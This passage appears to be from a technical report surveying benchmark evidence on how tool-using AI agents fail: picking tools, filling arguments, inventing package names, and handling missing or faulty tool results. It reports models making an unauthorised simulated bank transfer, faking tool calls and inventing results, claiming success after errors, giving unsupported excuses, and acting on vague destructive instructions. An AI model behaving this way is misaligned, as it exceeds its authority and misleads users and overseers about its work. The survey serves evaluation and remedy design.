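*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one group of pairs, the model could complete the first task but lacked a tool it needed for the second. To pass, a model had to carry out the first task and explicitly refuse or ask for help on the second, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

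The average across models was 67%, which made missing tools the easiest of the benchmark's eight categories. The category has fewer than 40 pairs, and each model attempted them once, so small differences mean little. The large ones are still striking:

| Model | Passed both tasks | Refused correctly, when it had completed the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% |
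| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.1 did much worse than the older GPT-5, so developers should repeat this test when they upgrade a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in this category and also completed 90.5% of the ordinary tasks across the benchmark, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between usefulness and restraint. Liu and colleagues did not switch reasoning on and off, so their results cannot show whether reasoning made any particular model worse.

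A model could fail the second task by inventing a tool, by stopping without explanation, or by noticing that a tool was missing and continuing regardless. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing, then made an unauthorised transfer of 500 dollars in the simulated bank.

### Large catalogues and similar tools

A model with a suitable tool can still overlook it among the others. Many applications now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model use tools from many suppliers. Adding a supplier takes little work, so a model can quickly gain many tools whose developers did not coordinate with one another. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that work well separately can make a system less effective when they are available together. The model may take more steps,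 use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

The model chooses on the basis of text. In the words of tldv's *tl;dr on MCP Server Failures*, a software company's post about testing live servers, a tool's description is "not the documentation but the routing interface". Names matter too, and Qi and colleagues found that renaming a tool can be enough to change the choice. Suppose the shop describes its two tools like this:

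```
refund_item:    Refunds a customer for an item.
partial_refund: Refunds a customer for an item.
```

For the scratched lamp, only the word "partial" separates them. Better descriptions would explain when to use each tool and when to use the other:

```
refund_item:    Refunds the full price of one item that the customer
                is returning or never received. For damaged items the
                customer is keeping, use partial_refund.
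partial_refund: Refunds up to 20 dollars for a damaged item that the
                customer is keeping. Ask first if this is unclear.
```

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose badly among plausible alternatives. Its 1,000 tasks cover 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools in total. Each task gave the model between 6 and 37 tools, about 15 on average. The model needed about four of them, and the rest were distractors from similar categories. The requests never named a tool. A model passed a task if its final answer earned at least 75% of the credit for a list of required facts.

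The 20 models passed 65.4% of the tasks on average. Software then assigned each of about 6,900 failures a main cause. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 9.0% of the failures and making no tool call for 10.5%. Together, these selection errors caused about a fifth of the failures, or nearly 7 in every 100 attempts.

| Model | Failures due to a wrong tool | Failures due to no tool call |
|---|---|---|
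| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| o3 Pro | 6.6% | 40.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 failed 209 of the 1,000 tasks, about four of them because it called a wrong tool and about 19 because it called none. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the newer model's failures involved fewer wrong tools and more missing calls. OpenAI's o3 Pro, though a strong reasoning model, was the extreme case, calling none of its available tools on more than 200 tasks that required one. In The Reasoning Trap's experiments, reasoning models faked calls to tools they did not have. Like o3 Pro, they answered without the evidence they needed.

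MCP-Atlas gives little information about unnecessary calls. Every task needs tools, and the score depends only on the final answer, so extra calls don't lower it. An evaluation of a system that can change records needs to count unrequested calls separately.

### Searching for tools

Large catalogues also take up space. If each definition took 300 tokens, 220 tools would use 66,000 tokens before the customer had written a word. A developer can avoid this by letting the model search for tools when it needs them:

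1. The harness keeps the full catalogue outside the model's context. It gives the model a search tool and perhaps a few tools that most conversations need.
2. The model writes a query, such as "refund damaged item".
3. Search software compares the query with the names and descriptions in the catalogue, by shared words or by similarity of meaning, and returns the closest few definitions.
4. The harness adds those definitions to the context, and the model chooses among them.

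A shorter list leaves fewer distractors, but the search can miss the right tool. The model may describe the task in different words from the catalogue, or the tool may rank sixth when the software returns five. The model may also not search at all. After a failed search, the model is in much the same position as in the distractor test, with a request and a few irrelevant tools. Calling one of them would be wrong, but refusing the request would also be wrong, because the right tool exists and another search might find it.

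A small calculation shows how accurate the search has to be. If it finds each needed tool with probability r, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all n tools for a task is:

P(all found) = rⁿ

MCP-Atlas tasks need about four tools each. If r, the chance that search finds each needed tool, is 95%, the model would have all four only 81% of the time. With about 15 tools in view, wrong choices caused only about 3% of attempts to fail. Even if search prevented all of those failures, r would have to exceed 99.2% for search to save more tasks than it lost. r can be lower if the model searches again after a miss, and search helps more when the full list is so long that wrong choices are common. For a team with 15 tools, it makes more sense to load them all and improve their descriptions.

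### How much of total failure selection explains

To measure the harm from distractors directly, *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* gave five agents (models that work through a task by calling tools) only the correct tools on 427 MCP-Atlas tasks. The gains were modest, and many failures remained in which agents did not continue the work, write precise requests, use the returned evidence or keep the run stable.

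MCP-Atlas's own figures suggest why. Wrong tools were the main cause of failure in about 3.1% of all attempts. If the model had chosen correctly in every one of these and then succeeded at the average rate of 65.4%, the pass rate would have risen by only about two points:

0.031 × 0.654 ≈ 0.020

Even that may be generous, because tasks that confuse a model about tools are probably harder than average in other ways.

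However, removing distractors fixes only part of the selection problem, because an agent with only the correct tools can still answer from memory or call one of them at the wrong moment. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much agents would improve by better deciding when to call a tool, which is the larger problem for a model like o3 Pro. Bandi and colleagues attribute a fifth of failures to a wrong tool or no tool, and this is a better estimate of the share caused by selection on these tasks. That figure covers 20 models of very different quality, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the share is closer to a tenth.

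The five-agent study also tested giving agents guidance about which evidence was missing and which tools would supply it. Guidance during the work helped more than feedback after the final answer, but many failures remained or moved to a later stage. In individual runs, some agents used the same relevant tools and still got different results, partly because some wrote more precise queries.

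## Filling in the arguments: where each value comes from

A model that has chosen the right tool still has to fill in the tool's arguments. Strong models now nearly always get the form right. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, examined the failed calls of seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema. The rest were valid in form but contained a wrong value. They also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested sequences of calls. The model received the correct tool for each call but no worked examples, and it filled in 33.4% of the calls correctly. A single field that differed from the reference answer made the whole call count as wrong, so some of these failures may have been harmless.

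To find such a value, an auditor has to know where the right one should have come from.

### Five sources

Suppose the owner of the broken lamp wants a replacement instead of a refund, and the model has a tool for booking deliveries. The tool's arguments can come from five places.

| Source | Example in the delivery call |
|---|---|
| Fixed by code | The account number, which the harness has from the customer's login |
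| Stated by the user | "Leave it with the neighbour" |
| Copied from a tool result | The code LAMP-1, from the order record |
| Computed | The calendar date for "next Saturday" |
| Inferred | A morning slot, because the last delivery came in the morning |

A default value belongs in the first row if code fills it in, and in the last if the model has to decide that it applies. A default can be correct without appearing in the conversation. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which 77% of default values were correct, compared with 75% of values visible in the conversation. Automatic judges, however, accepted correct defaults much less often than correct visible values.

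Code can also supply a wrong value. If the harness kept the previous caller's session open, every argument it filled in would belong to another customer. But the fault would recur under the same conditions, which makes it easier to find than a model's occasional mistake.

Even when the user states a value, the model can get it wrong in the call. In an example from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a user wants search suggestions for "Bonds" in Australia, and the tool requires a short region code. If the model writes "Australia", the tool rejects the call. If it writes "US", the tool returns suggestions for the wrong country. Dates carry the same risk, because 03/04 means 3 April to a customer in London and 4 March to one in New York, and both are valid dates.

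To copy a value from an earlier tool result, the model first has to find the right one. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, ParamBench, from the interfaces of a cloud-network system, where one tool returns a network's identifier and the next tool needs it. The results can have dozens of fields and several layers of nesting, and models frequently pick the wrong field or the wrong item in a list. The value may also no longer be in the model's context. Ma and colleagues point to a trimmer in OpenAI's agent toolkit that shortens tool outputs above 500 characters once they are more than two turns old. In one of their examples, the identifier of a rental car was at character 2,946 of a search result. If that part of the result were trimmed, the model couldn't copy the identifier, though it could search again or make one up.

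Computed values depend on facts that the call may not show. At eight on a Tuesday morning in December, a customer in Sydney asks for delivery "tomorrow". The server is in London, where it is still Monday evening, so a model that uses the server's clock books Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Unit mistakes are just as easy to miss. If the product page gives the lamp's weight as four pounds, passing `weight_kg=4` more than doubles it.

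Inferred values have the weakest support. A request to delete "the old export" could mean `exports/old.csv` or `exports/2024.csv`, and if both files exist, either call will succeed. Inferred search filters are harder to notice because the results look complete. In another example from Xiong and colleagues, a project manager asked for job options in the tech industry, and the model restricted the search to the United States, although the user had not mentioned a country. Optional fields can also leave out results. If a customer asks for all open orders and the model adds `limit=10`, the call returns no more than ten.

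A required field can force a model to invent a value. In one *PhantomFill* (2026) test, a model reported a customer's mood in all 20 trials without ever seeing the customer's words. Other fields are required only when another field has a particular value. For example, one ParamBench interface needs `NextHopId` only when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Yu and colleagues note that such rules rarely appear in machine-readable form, so the model has to work them out from the descriptions.

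A small incident from November 2026 shows that an entire order can lack a source. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports, based on the investor Matt Smith's own account and screenshots, that he received 72 eggs after an AI agent filled an online shopping cart. The agent had added four cartons of 18, a real product in a plausible quantity, and Smith had checked out the cart. When Smith asked why it had added the eggs, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no such line, and if he is right, the agent's explanation was also unsupported.

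### Butterfly Effects in Toolchains

Xiong and colleagues tried to distinguish errors caused by the model from errors caused by its inputs. They first studied runs of ToolLLaMA, an early open model trained to use tools, and sorted the faulty arguments into five categories. Three annotators refined the categories until they agreed almost perfectly.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
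| Missing information | The call omits a detail that the task needs | To guess the gender of an Alex from the United States, the model sends the name without the country |
| Redundant information | The call adds a valid parameter that nobody asked for | The job search limited to the United States |
| Hallucinated name | The call uses a parameter that the tool does not have | `page_size="5"`, when the user wanted page 5 |
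| Task deviation | A value departs from the request | "US" for Australia |
| Specification mismatch | A value breaks the documented format | "world" as a region |

The researchers then collected 600 correct runs from each of four models and used them as an answer key. They repeated each run 15 times, changing the inputs in a different way each time, which produced 9,000 altered runs per model.

| Input | Changes |
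|---|---|
| Tool documentation (6) | Remove the descriptions of required parameters; remove all examples; substitute descriptions from unrelated tools; give the wrong data types; swap two descriptions; change the order of the descriptions |
| User's request (4) | Remove the first detail; remove the last detail; replace details with complicated phrases; add distracting details that resemble the real ones |
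| Tool results (5) | Replace field names with labels such as "Object_1"; add "ID_" to identifiers; rewrite field names in camel case; rewrite them with underscores; break the JSON |

A few of the results show the pattern. Each figure is the percentage of runs with that failure.

| Failure and change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToolLLaMA-v2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task deviation, first detail removed from the request | 58.2 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 41.7 |
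| Task deviation, wrong data types in the documentation | 46.0 | 37.8 | 49.0 | 14.2 |
| Task deviation, field names in camel case | 19.0 | 0.7 | 20.2 | 6.8 |
| Specification mismatch, wrong data types in the documentation | 23.2 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 20.5 |
| Hallucinated name, lowest and highest rate across all 15 changes | 0.3–1.3 | 0–0.3 | 0–0.2 | 1.2–3.7 |

The camel-case row is a rough baseline. Writing `userName` instead of `user_name` should not change a value, yet GPT-4o-mini gave different arguments than before in a fifth of the runs. Much of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, so removing a detail accounts for about 30 of the 50 points for this model. Without the detail, the model could match the answer key only by luck or from context, so the test was bound to produce a high failure rate. The models' tendency to make up a value and call the tool anyway is more informative.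 With the first detail missing, the tools still reported success for 97.8% of GPT-4o-mini's calls.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that invented parameter names stem mainly from the model, because their rate barely moved when the inputs changed, and that the other failures stem mainly from the inputs. The evidence on wrong data types supports the conclusion about inputs well. The conclusion about invented names is less secure, because none of the 15 changes altered the parameter names in the documentation. In the "Bonds" example, one failed call used `query` where the tool's parameter was `q`, and a clearer name might have prevented that error. The counts are also small, since even the highest rate, 3.7%, is only 22 of 600 runs. In any case, strict mode now blocks invented names.

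More than half of the failed runs contained more than one kind of failure, and redundant information was especially likely to lead to task deviation.

For invented names, the team recommends fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. The other remedies follow the three inputs:

- Documentation should be complete and accurate, with a few examples and an automatic check of data types.
- Users should get templates that show which details a tool needs.
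- Tools should return results in one consistent format, name shared parameters the same way, and write error messages that help the model correct its call. A length limit should not cut a result off in the middle of its structure.

The experiments damaged inputs but did not test repairs, so they support these remedies only indirectly. Correcting a wrong data type is clearly worthwhile. Templates seem better suited to trained staff than to a customer who types one sentence.

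### Do models ask or guess?

Xiong and colleagues used single-turn conversations, so a model that lacked a detail could not get it from the user. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested models both with and without a way to get missing details from the user. They wrote 575 solvable queries, then made 599 versions with a key detail removed and 575 with a necessary tool removed. The benchmark draws on 906 working tools. In their opening example, a user asks for a translation of their name without giving it, and the model translates the words "my name".

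The researchers asked each model whether a query contained enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the gap in 42% of the incomplete queries and GPT-4o in 18%. GPT-4o still passed slightly more of these tasks, 36% against 31%. In 33% of cases, GPT-4o said it had enough information and then passed. One query asked about today's stock performance without naming a company, and a model could pass by assuming the S&P 500, the best-known American index. Such a guess counts as a success in the pass rate, but it could still be a hallucination under Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's strict rule.

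When Claude and GPT-4o could ask a person questions, each passed 61% of the incomplete queries. A person's help did not change their pass rates when a tool was missing, which were 25% for Claude and 28% for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models still guess when details are missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks, including some from MCP-Atlas. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original MCP-Atlas task at least once in three attempts. With two details missing, it solved 38.7%, and with a simulated user available to answer questions, 80.6%. The recovery is more informative than the drop, because the team deliberately included tasks that agents could not solve without the missing detail. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. A vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than no phrase, because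 it often led to a confident wrong assumption, whereas a complete gap gave the agent a better chance of noticing that something was missing.

The effect is much more serious when the tool changes something. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 instructions for routine operations such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They tested five combinations of model and harness and turned off requests for confirmation. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the combination, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task required. The agent hit a wrong object in 9.6% of these runs when the instruction identified its target uniquely, and in 75.1% at the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" matched several candidates.

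How often an agent asked depended on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3% or 44.5%, depending on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs under an open-source harness and 31.8% under OpenAI's own. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness offers an explicit way to ask, but they did not test this. If they are right, a developer can get the same model to ask more often by adding a tool for asking questions.

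An unstated rule is much harder to notice than a missing target, because it leaves no empty parameter to prompt the model to ask about it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks with five models and four harnesses, leaving out the goal, the context or the constraints. When the user did not state the constraints, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every finished run broke an unstated rule, such as a ban on reading certain files.

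Across the incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three harnesses and in 26.6% under the fourth. Huang and colleagues left these questions unanswered and estimated the effect of an answer by substituting the same system's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

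### What each choice costs

Pu and colleagues list three costs of asking: it interrupts someone, it delays the work, and too many questions wear down the user's trust. Let c be the total cost of a question, L the cost of a wrong call, and p the chance that the model's guess is right. If the answer settles the matter, asking is cheaper than guessing when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a question costs the shop 50 cents and sending the wrong item costs 40 dollars. A guess that is right 95% of the time costs 0.05 × 40 = 2 dollars on average, four times as much as the question. Guessing is cheaper only if p, the probability that the guess is right, is above 1 − 0.50/40, or 98.75%. For a search of the shop's help pages, where a wrong query costs perhaps two cents, even a guess that is certain to be wrong is cheaper than a question.

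A model also has to recognise when a request is unclear. If 100 of 1,000 delivery requests don't identify the item, and a guess on those is right half the time, a model that always guesses will get the item wrong in about 50 of them.

| Policy | Questions | Wrong deliveries | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Ask only about the unclear requests | 100 | 0 | 50 |
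| Ask about 80% of the unclear requests and 10% of the clear ones | 170 | 10 | 485 |

The model in the last row has fairly good judgement, yet it saves only 15 dollars compared with asking every time. It misses 20 unclear requests, which lead to ten wrong deliveries costing 400 dollars. A developer therefore needs to know how well a model judges when to ask as well as how often it asks. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training models to ask, reports both figures. Its model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in judgement.

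*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds a measure of how much a question would clarify what the user wants. This matters because a question that leaves the same two items possible costs 50 cents without narrowing the choice.

L matters a great deal in the calculation, but it hardly affected the agents that Ji and colleagues tested. The agents acted on 65.5% of instructions when a mistake would stay contained and on 64.0% when it would affect a shared or production system. A developer should therefore not rely on the model to be more careful with a dangerous tool. The harness can require confirmation for that tool however confident the model is.

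Instead of asking the user, the model may be able to look the value up, as some models did in Xiong and colleagues' tests when another tool could supply a missing detail. It can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, classes this separately from asking and from failing to notice the gap. Stating an assumption works well for a stock price, because a user who sees "assuming you mean the S&P 500" can correct it, but it works badly for a delivery that has left the warehouse before the user can respond.

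### Invented package names

An invented identifier often leads to an error or an empty result, as BOND-1 did at Siemens. With software packages, however, an outsider can register the invented name. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding agent passes the package's name to an installer as an argument. The installation fails if nobody has registered the name, but if an outsider has, the installer fetches that person's code.

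Spracklen and colleagues presented the main study of the problem at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the prompts were about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by language models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

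Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models with the same prompts. In the paper's November 2026 version, the models' rates of invented package mentions ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was in the middle of the group at 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed in this small sample. But the best of the five did no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the original study.

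These rates depend heavily on which models are tested and what counts as an invention. Checking against the live registries and removing correct import statements whose module name differs from the package name lowered Churilov's figures by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a much higher average for Python, 24.7% across eight models. That average would have been 32.3% without a correction for modules that come with Python.

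All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. Outsiders registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

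PackMonitor tries to stop a model from writing the name of a package that does not exist. That prevents failed installations, but it does not stop the model from naming a malicious package that someone has registered. For an agent that installs software by itself, a better source of package names is the project's existing list of dependencies or a company-approved list. A person should review any package that is on neither list.

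### A source for every parameter

The same approach works for any tool. A developer can write down, before the system goes live, where each value may come from.

1. List every parameter of every tool, including the optional ones.
2. Give each an allowed source, down to the individual field. "The order record" is too broad for a refund amount, because it contains the order total as well as the lamp's price.
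3. Remove from the schema every parameter that code can fill in.
4. Reduce what the model has to write for the rest. It can pick an item from a short list, or pass on the words "next Saturday" and leave the calendar to code.
5. Decide what happens when the source has no value.
6. Record the source in the log next to the value.

For the replacement lamp, the result could look like this:

| Parameter | Allowed source | If there is no value |
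|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | Code, from the current conversation; not in the schema | Stop |
| `weight_kg` | Code, from the product record; not in the schema | Stop |
| `item_id` | The item codes on this order | Ask which item |
| `date` | The user's words, which code converts in the customer's time zone | Ask for a date |
| `address_id` | The addresses saved in this account | Ask for an address |
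| `note` | The user's words | Leave it out |

The model now has four parameters to fill in instead of six. Removing a parameter is more dependable than training the model to fill it in better. For example, Yu and colleagues' training method raised a small model's score on ParamBench from 23.0% to 28.7%, so more than two-thirds of its calls still contained an error.

Each tool needs its own list. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) points out that a parameter called `query` may hold harmless search text in one tool and a command that changes a database in another. The same goes for `path`, `filter` and `id`. A rule based only on the parameter's name would treat both uses alike.

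*SAP* (2026), a method for producing training conversations, shows how to keep the record in step 6. It tags every argument with a declared source. If that source is unusable, the software may take the value from somewhere else, but it keeps the original source in a separate field. An auditor of a live system could use the same record to find every argument that came from a substitute source.

A rule that every item in a shopping cart must match a line on the list would have kept out Smith's eggs, but it wouldn't stop a model from choosing the vase instead of the lamp. To catch that mistake, the harness can show the customer the item's name and picture before it books the delivery.

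## Using the result: ignored, misread and invented outputs

Even after a correct call, the model still writes the reply itself. Suppose the customer with order 88213 asks how much the shop has refunded so far, and a tool returns the first of two pages:

```
{"status": "ok", "page": 1, "pages": 2,
 "refunds": [{"item_id": "LAMP-1", "amount": 60}]}
```

The second page contains a refund of 120 dollars for the rug, so the right answer is 180 dollars. The model could go wrong in several ways:

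- It could simulate the call, writing "I've checked your account" and a sum although the harness ran nothing.
- It could ignore the result and give 240 dollars, the order total from earlier in the conversation.
- It could treat the first page as complete and give 60 dollars as the total.
- It could report success after an error. If the customer also asks for a refund on the vase and the payment service returns an error, the model could still reply that the money is on its way.

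### Why an invented value looks like any other text

A model keeps no separate record of where each value in its replies came from. If h is the context and y is the model's latest reply, the harness joins them, and the model M computes the probabilities for the next token from the combined text:

h′ = h + y

p(next token) = M(h′)

The sentence "You've had 60 dollars back" is the same whether the model copied the 60 from a refund record or made it up, so it affects the next step in the same way. The chat template marks which messages came from a tool, but not the source of each value in a reply. The model can check the value against the record while the record is still in the context. Once the harness trims the record, only the model's own sentence remains, and a later call may use the invented value as an argument.

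When a model simulates a tool call, it may also invent the result. Models learn from transcripts in which a result follows each call, so after writing a call, a model is likely to write a result. Normally, the serving software stops the model at the end of a call and waits for the harness to return the real result. If the software doesn't recognise the form of the call, the model may carry on and write the result itself.

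*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) describes two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, whose logs contained no valid calls on any task that needed a tool. Some of their answers still cited a tool, using "Per" and the tool's name, and then gave plausible values. A parser fault may explain some of Mistral's missing calls, but GLM's log shows the behaviour clearly. The system prompt had told every model to cite tools in this way, so the citation showed only that the model had followed the template. An auditor has to check the harness's log to find out whether a tool ran.

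### Similar scores, different failures

Soni's benchmark contains 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 250 are control questions that a model should answer directly, and 750 need a tool, which returns a value that differs from the one a model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when a model would expect about $180 from its training data. An answer near $180 then suggests that the model ignored the result.

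A rule-based program and two judge models labelled each response by majority vote. The four failure labels are skipping a needed tool, ignoring its result, adding invented data to its result, and calling a tool unnecessarily. The clean-use rate is the share of the 750 tasks on which the model called the tool and reported its result faithfully. Grok-4.3 had the highest clean-use rate of the 19 models, at 86.33%, and the average was 75.02%. The last column below, calculated from Soni's figures, shows how often a model mishandled a result after calling a tool.

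| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented data | Unnecessary calls (control questions) | Mishandled results, per task with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 8.7% |
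| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 40.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same clean-use rate, but they need different remedies. Qwen's failures are nearly all skipped calls, which a harness can reduce by requiring a call. GPT-5.4-Mini skips fewer calls but mishandles results almost eight times as often, and requiring a call would not help with that. For most of the models, skipping calls was a much larger problem than mishandling results, although the label for skipped calls also covers refusals to answer.

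The models ignored results most often in finance. Across 17 models, without the two Llamas, the rule-based program put the median rate at 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices and valuations the models remember may compete with those the tools return. Some of the gap may come from labelling, because the program can mislabel a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result, and the three raters agreed least on finance.

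### When the tool returns nothing usable

The tool in Soni's tasks always returned a usable value, but the one in the test by Sethi and colleagues never did, even when the model retried. They wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as a bank balance or a patient's test result. Their main analysis covers the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide.

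Dishonest responses here include false reasons for refusing as well as unsupported values. "I am not able to access account balances" is false when the tool exists to look up balances. Under their standard deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses at these rates:

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark instead of the value | ok | 45.3% |
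| Corrupted text, such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

The overall rate was 14.10%. The top two rows probably overstate the danger, because the researchers also counted it as fabrication when the model repeated the unusable text. A customer who reads that their balance is `#Zx!!` will know something is wrong, but they may not notice that a balance of $4,182.30 is invented.

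The team also audited the system prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for when a tool fails. The most effective remedy they tested was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, and listed the cases that count as failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the payload, without giving it a way to declare failure, left the rate at 6.54%.

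The same addition was less effective with the frameworks' own prompts. With CrewAI's prompt, it cut the rate on held-out domains from 28.29% to 6.09%. Code can also read the status line. Almost half of the responses without one contained fabrications, so a harness could reasonably block them.

However, every payload in this benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Before adopting the status line, a developer should also test it on usable results and count how many the model marks FAILED.

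### Why partial data is worse than a refusal

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes tests on longer tasks with working files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks had a second route to the answer. The researchers injected nine types of fault: timeouts, denied permissions, missing files, malformed output, partial data, network errors, login failures, locked databases and crashed scripts. They compared four models' final answers with the known correct ones across 2,100 runs.

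| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but when it failed, it gave a false answer about half the time. The researchers labelled any wrong value stated as fact "fabricated", so the figures include some ordinary mistakes.

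Partial data caused the most fabrication, in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for a denied permission and 6.1% for a locked database. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table without warning. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. The 38.3% may be too low, because in 101 of the 324 partial-data runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing. If all the fabrications came from the other 223, the rate there was about 56%.

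The researchers call the cause silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data at face value and bases its answer on it. An agent can mistake half a table for an answer, unlike a refusal, because the table contains real numbers in the expected format. To test this, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
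|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 22.8% | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 23.5% | 16.0% |

This is good evidence for their account. The denial more than halved fabrication and raised the share of correct answers by 18.5 percentage points, presumably because agents that knew about the fault looked for the second route.

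The evidence from retries is weaker. On lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call no more than once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried three or more times. But partial data never looks like a failed call, so every run with that fault falls into the low-retry group and raises its rate. The comparison therefore can't show that retrying reduces fabrication.

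Truncation was the worst fault in this study but the least harmful of the unreported faults in Sethi and colleagues' test, at 3.5%. Sethi and colleagues removed the requested value itself, which left an obvious gap, while the other team removed some of the rows behind a total, so an agent could still calculate a total from the rest. A similar difference probably explains why an explicit error led to no dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' test but to some fabrication in the other study, where agents had other data from which to build a wrong answer.

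Agents fabricated more often when they had to act without written reasoning. The rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In The Reasoning Trap, by contrast, training models to reason made them more likely to fake calls to missing tools. A model can use written reasoning to question a suspicious result or to justify faking a call, so a developer should test for both fabricated results and faked calls.

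### What the monitor changed

The same team built a monitor, a second system that watches the agent and can send its answer back once for revision. Their first version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It worked badly: of 118 rejections, 39 hit correct answers and 46 hit wrong ones. The final version relies mainly on code:

1. After an error appears, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews each step and can tell the agent to change course, for instance to stop repeating a call that will never work.
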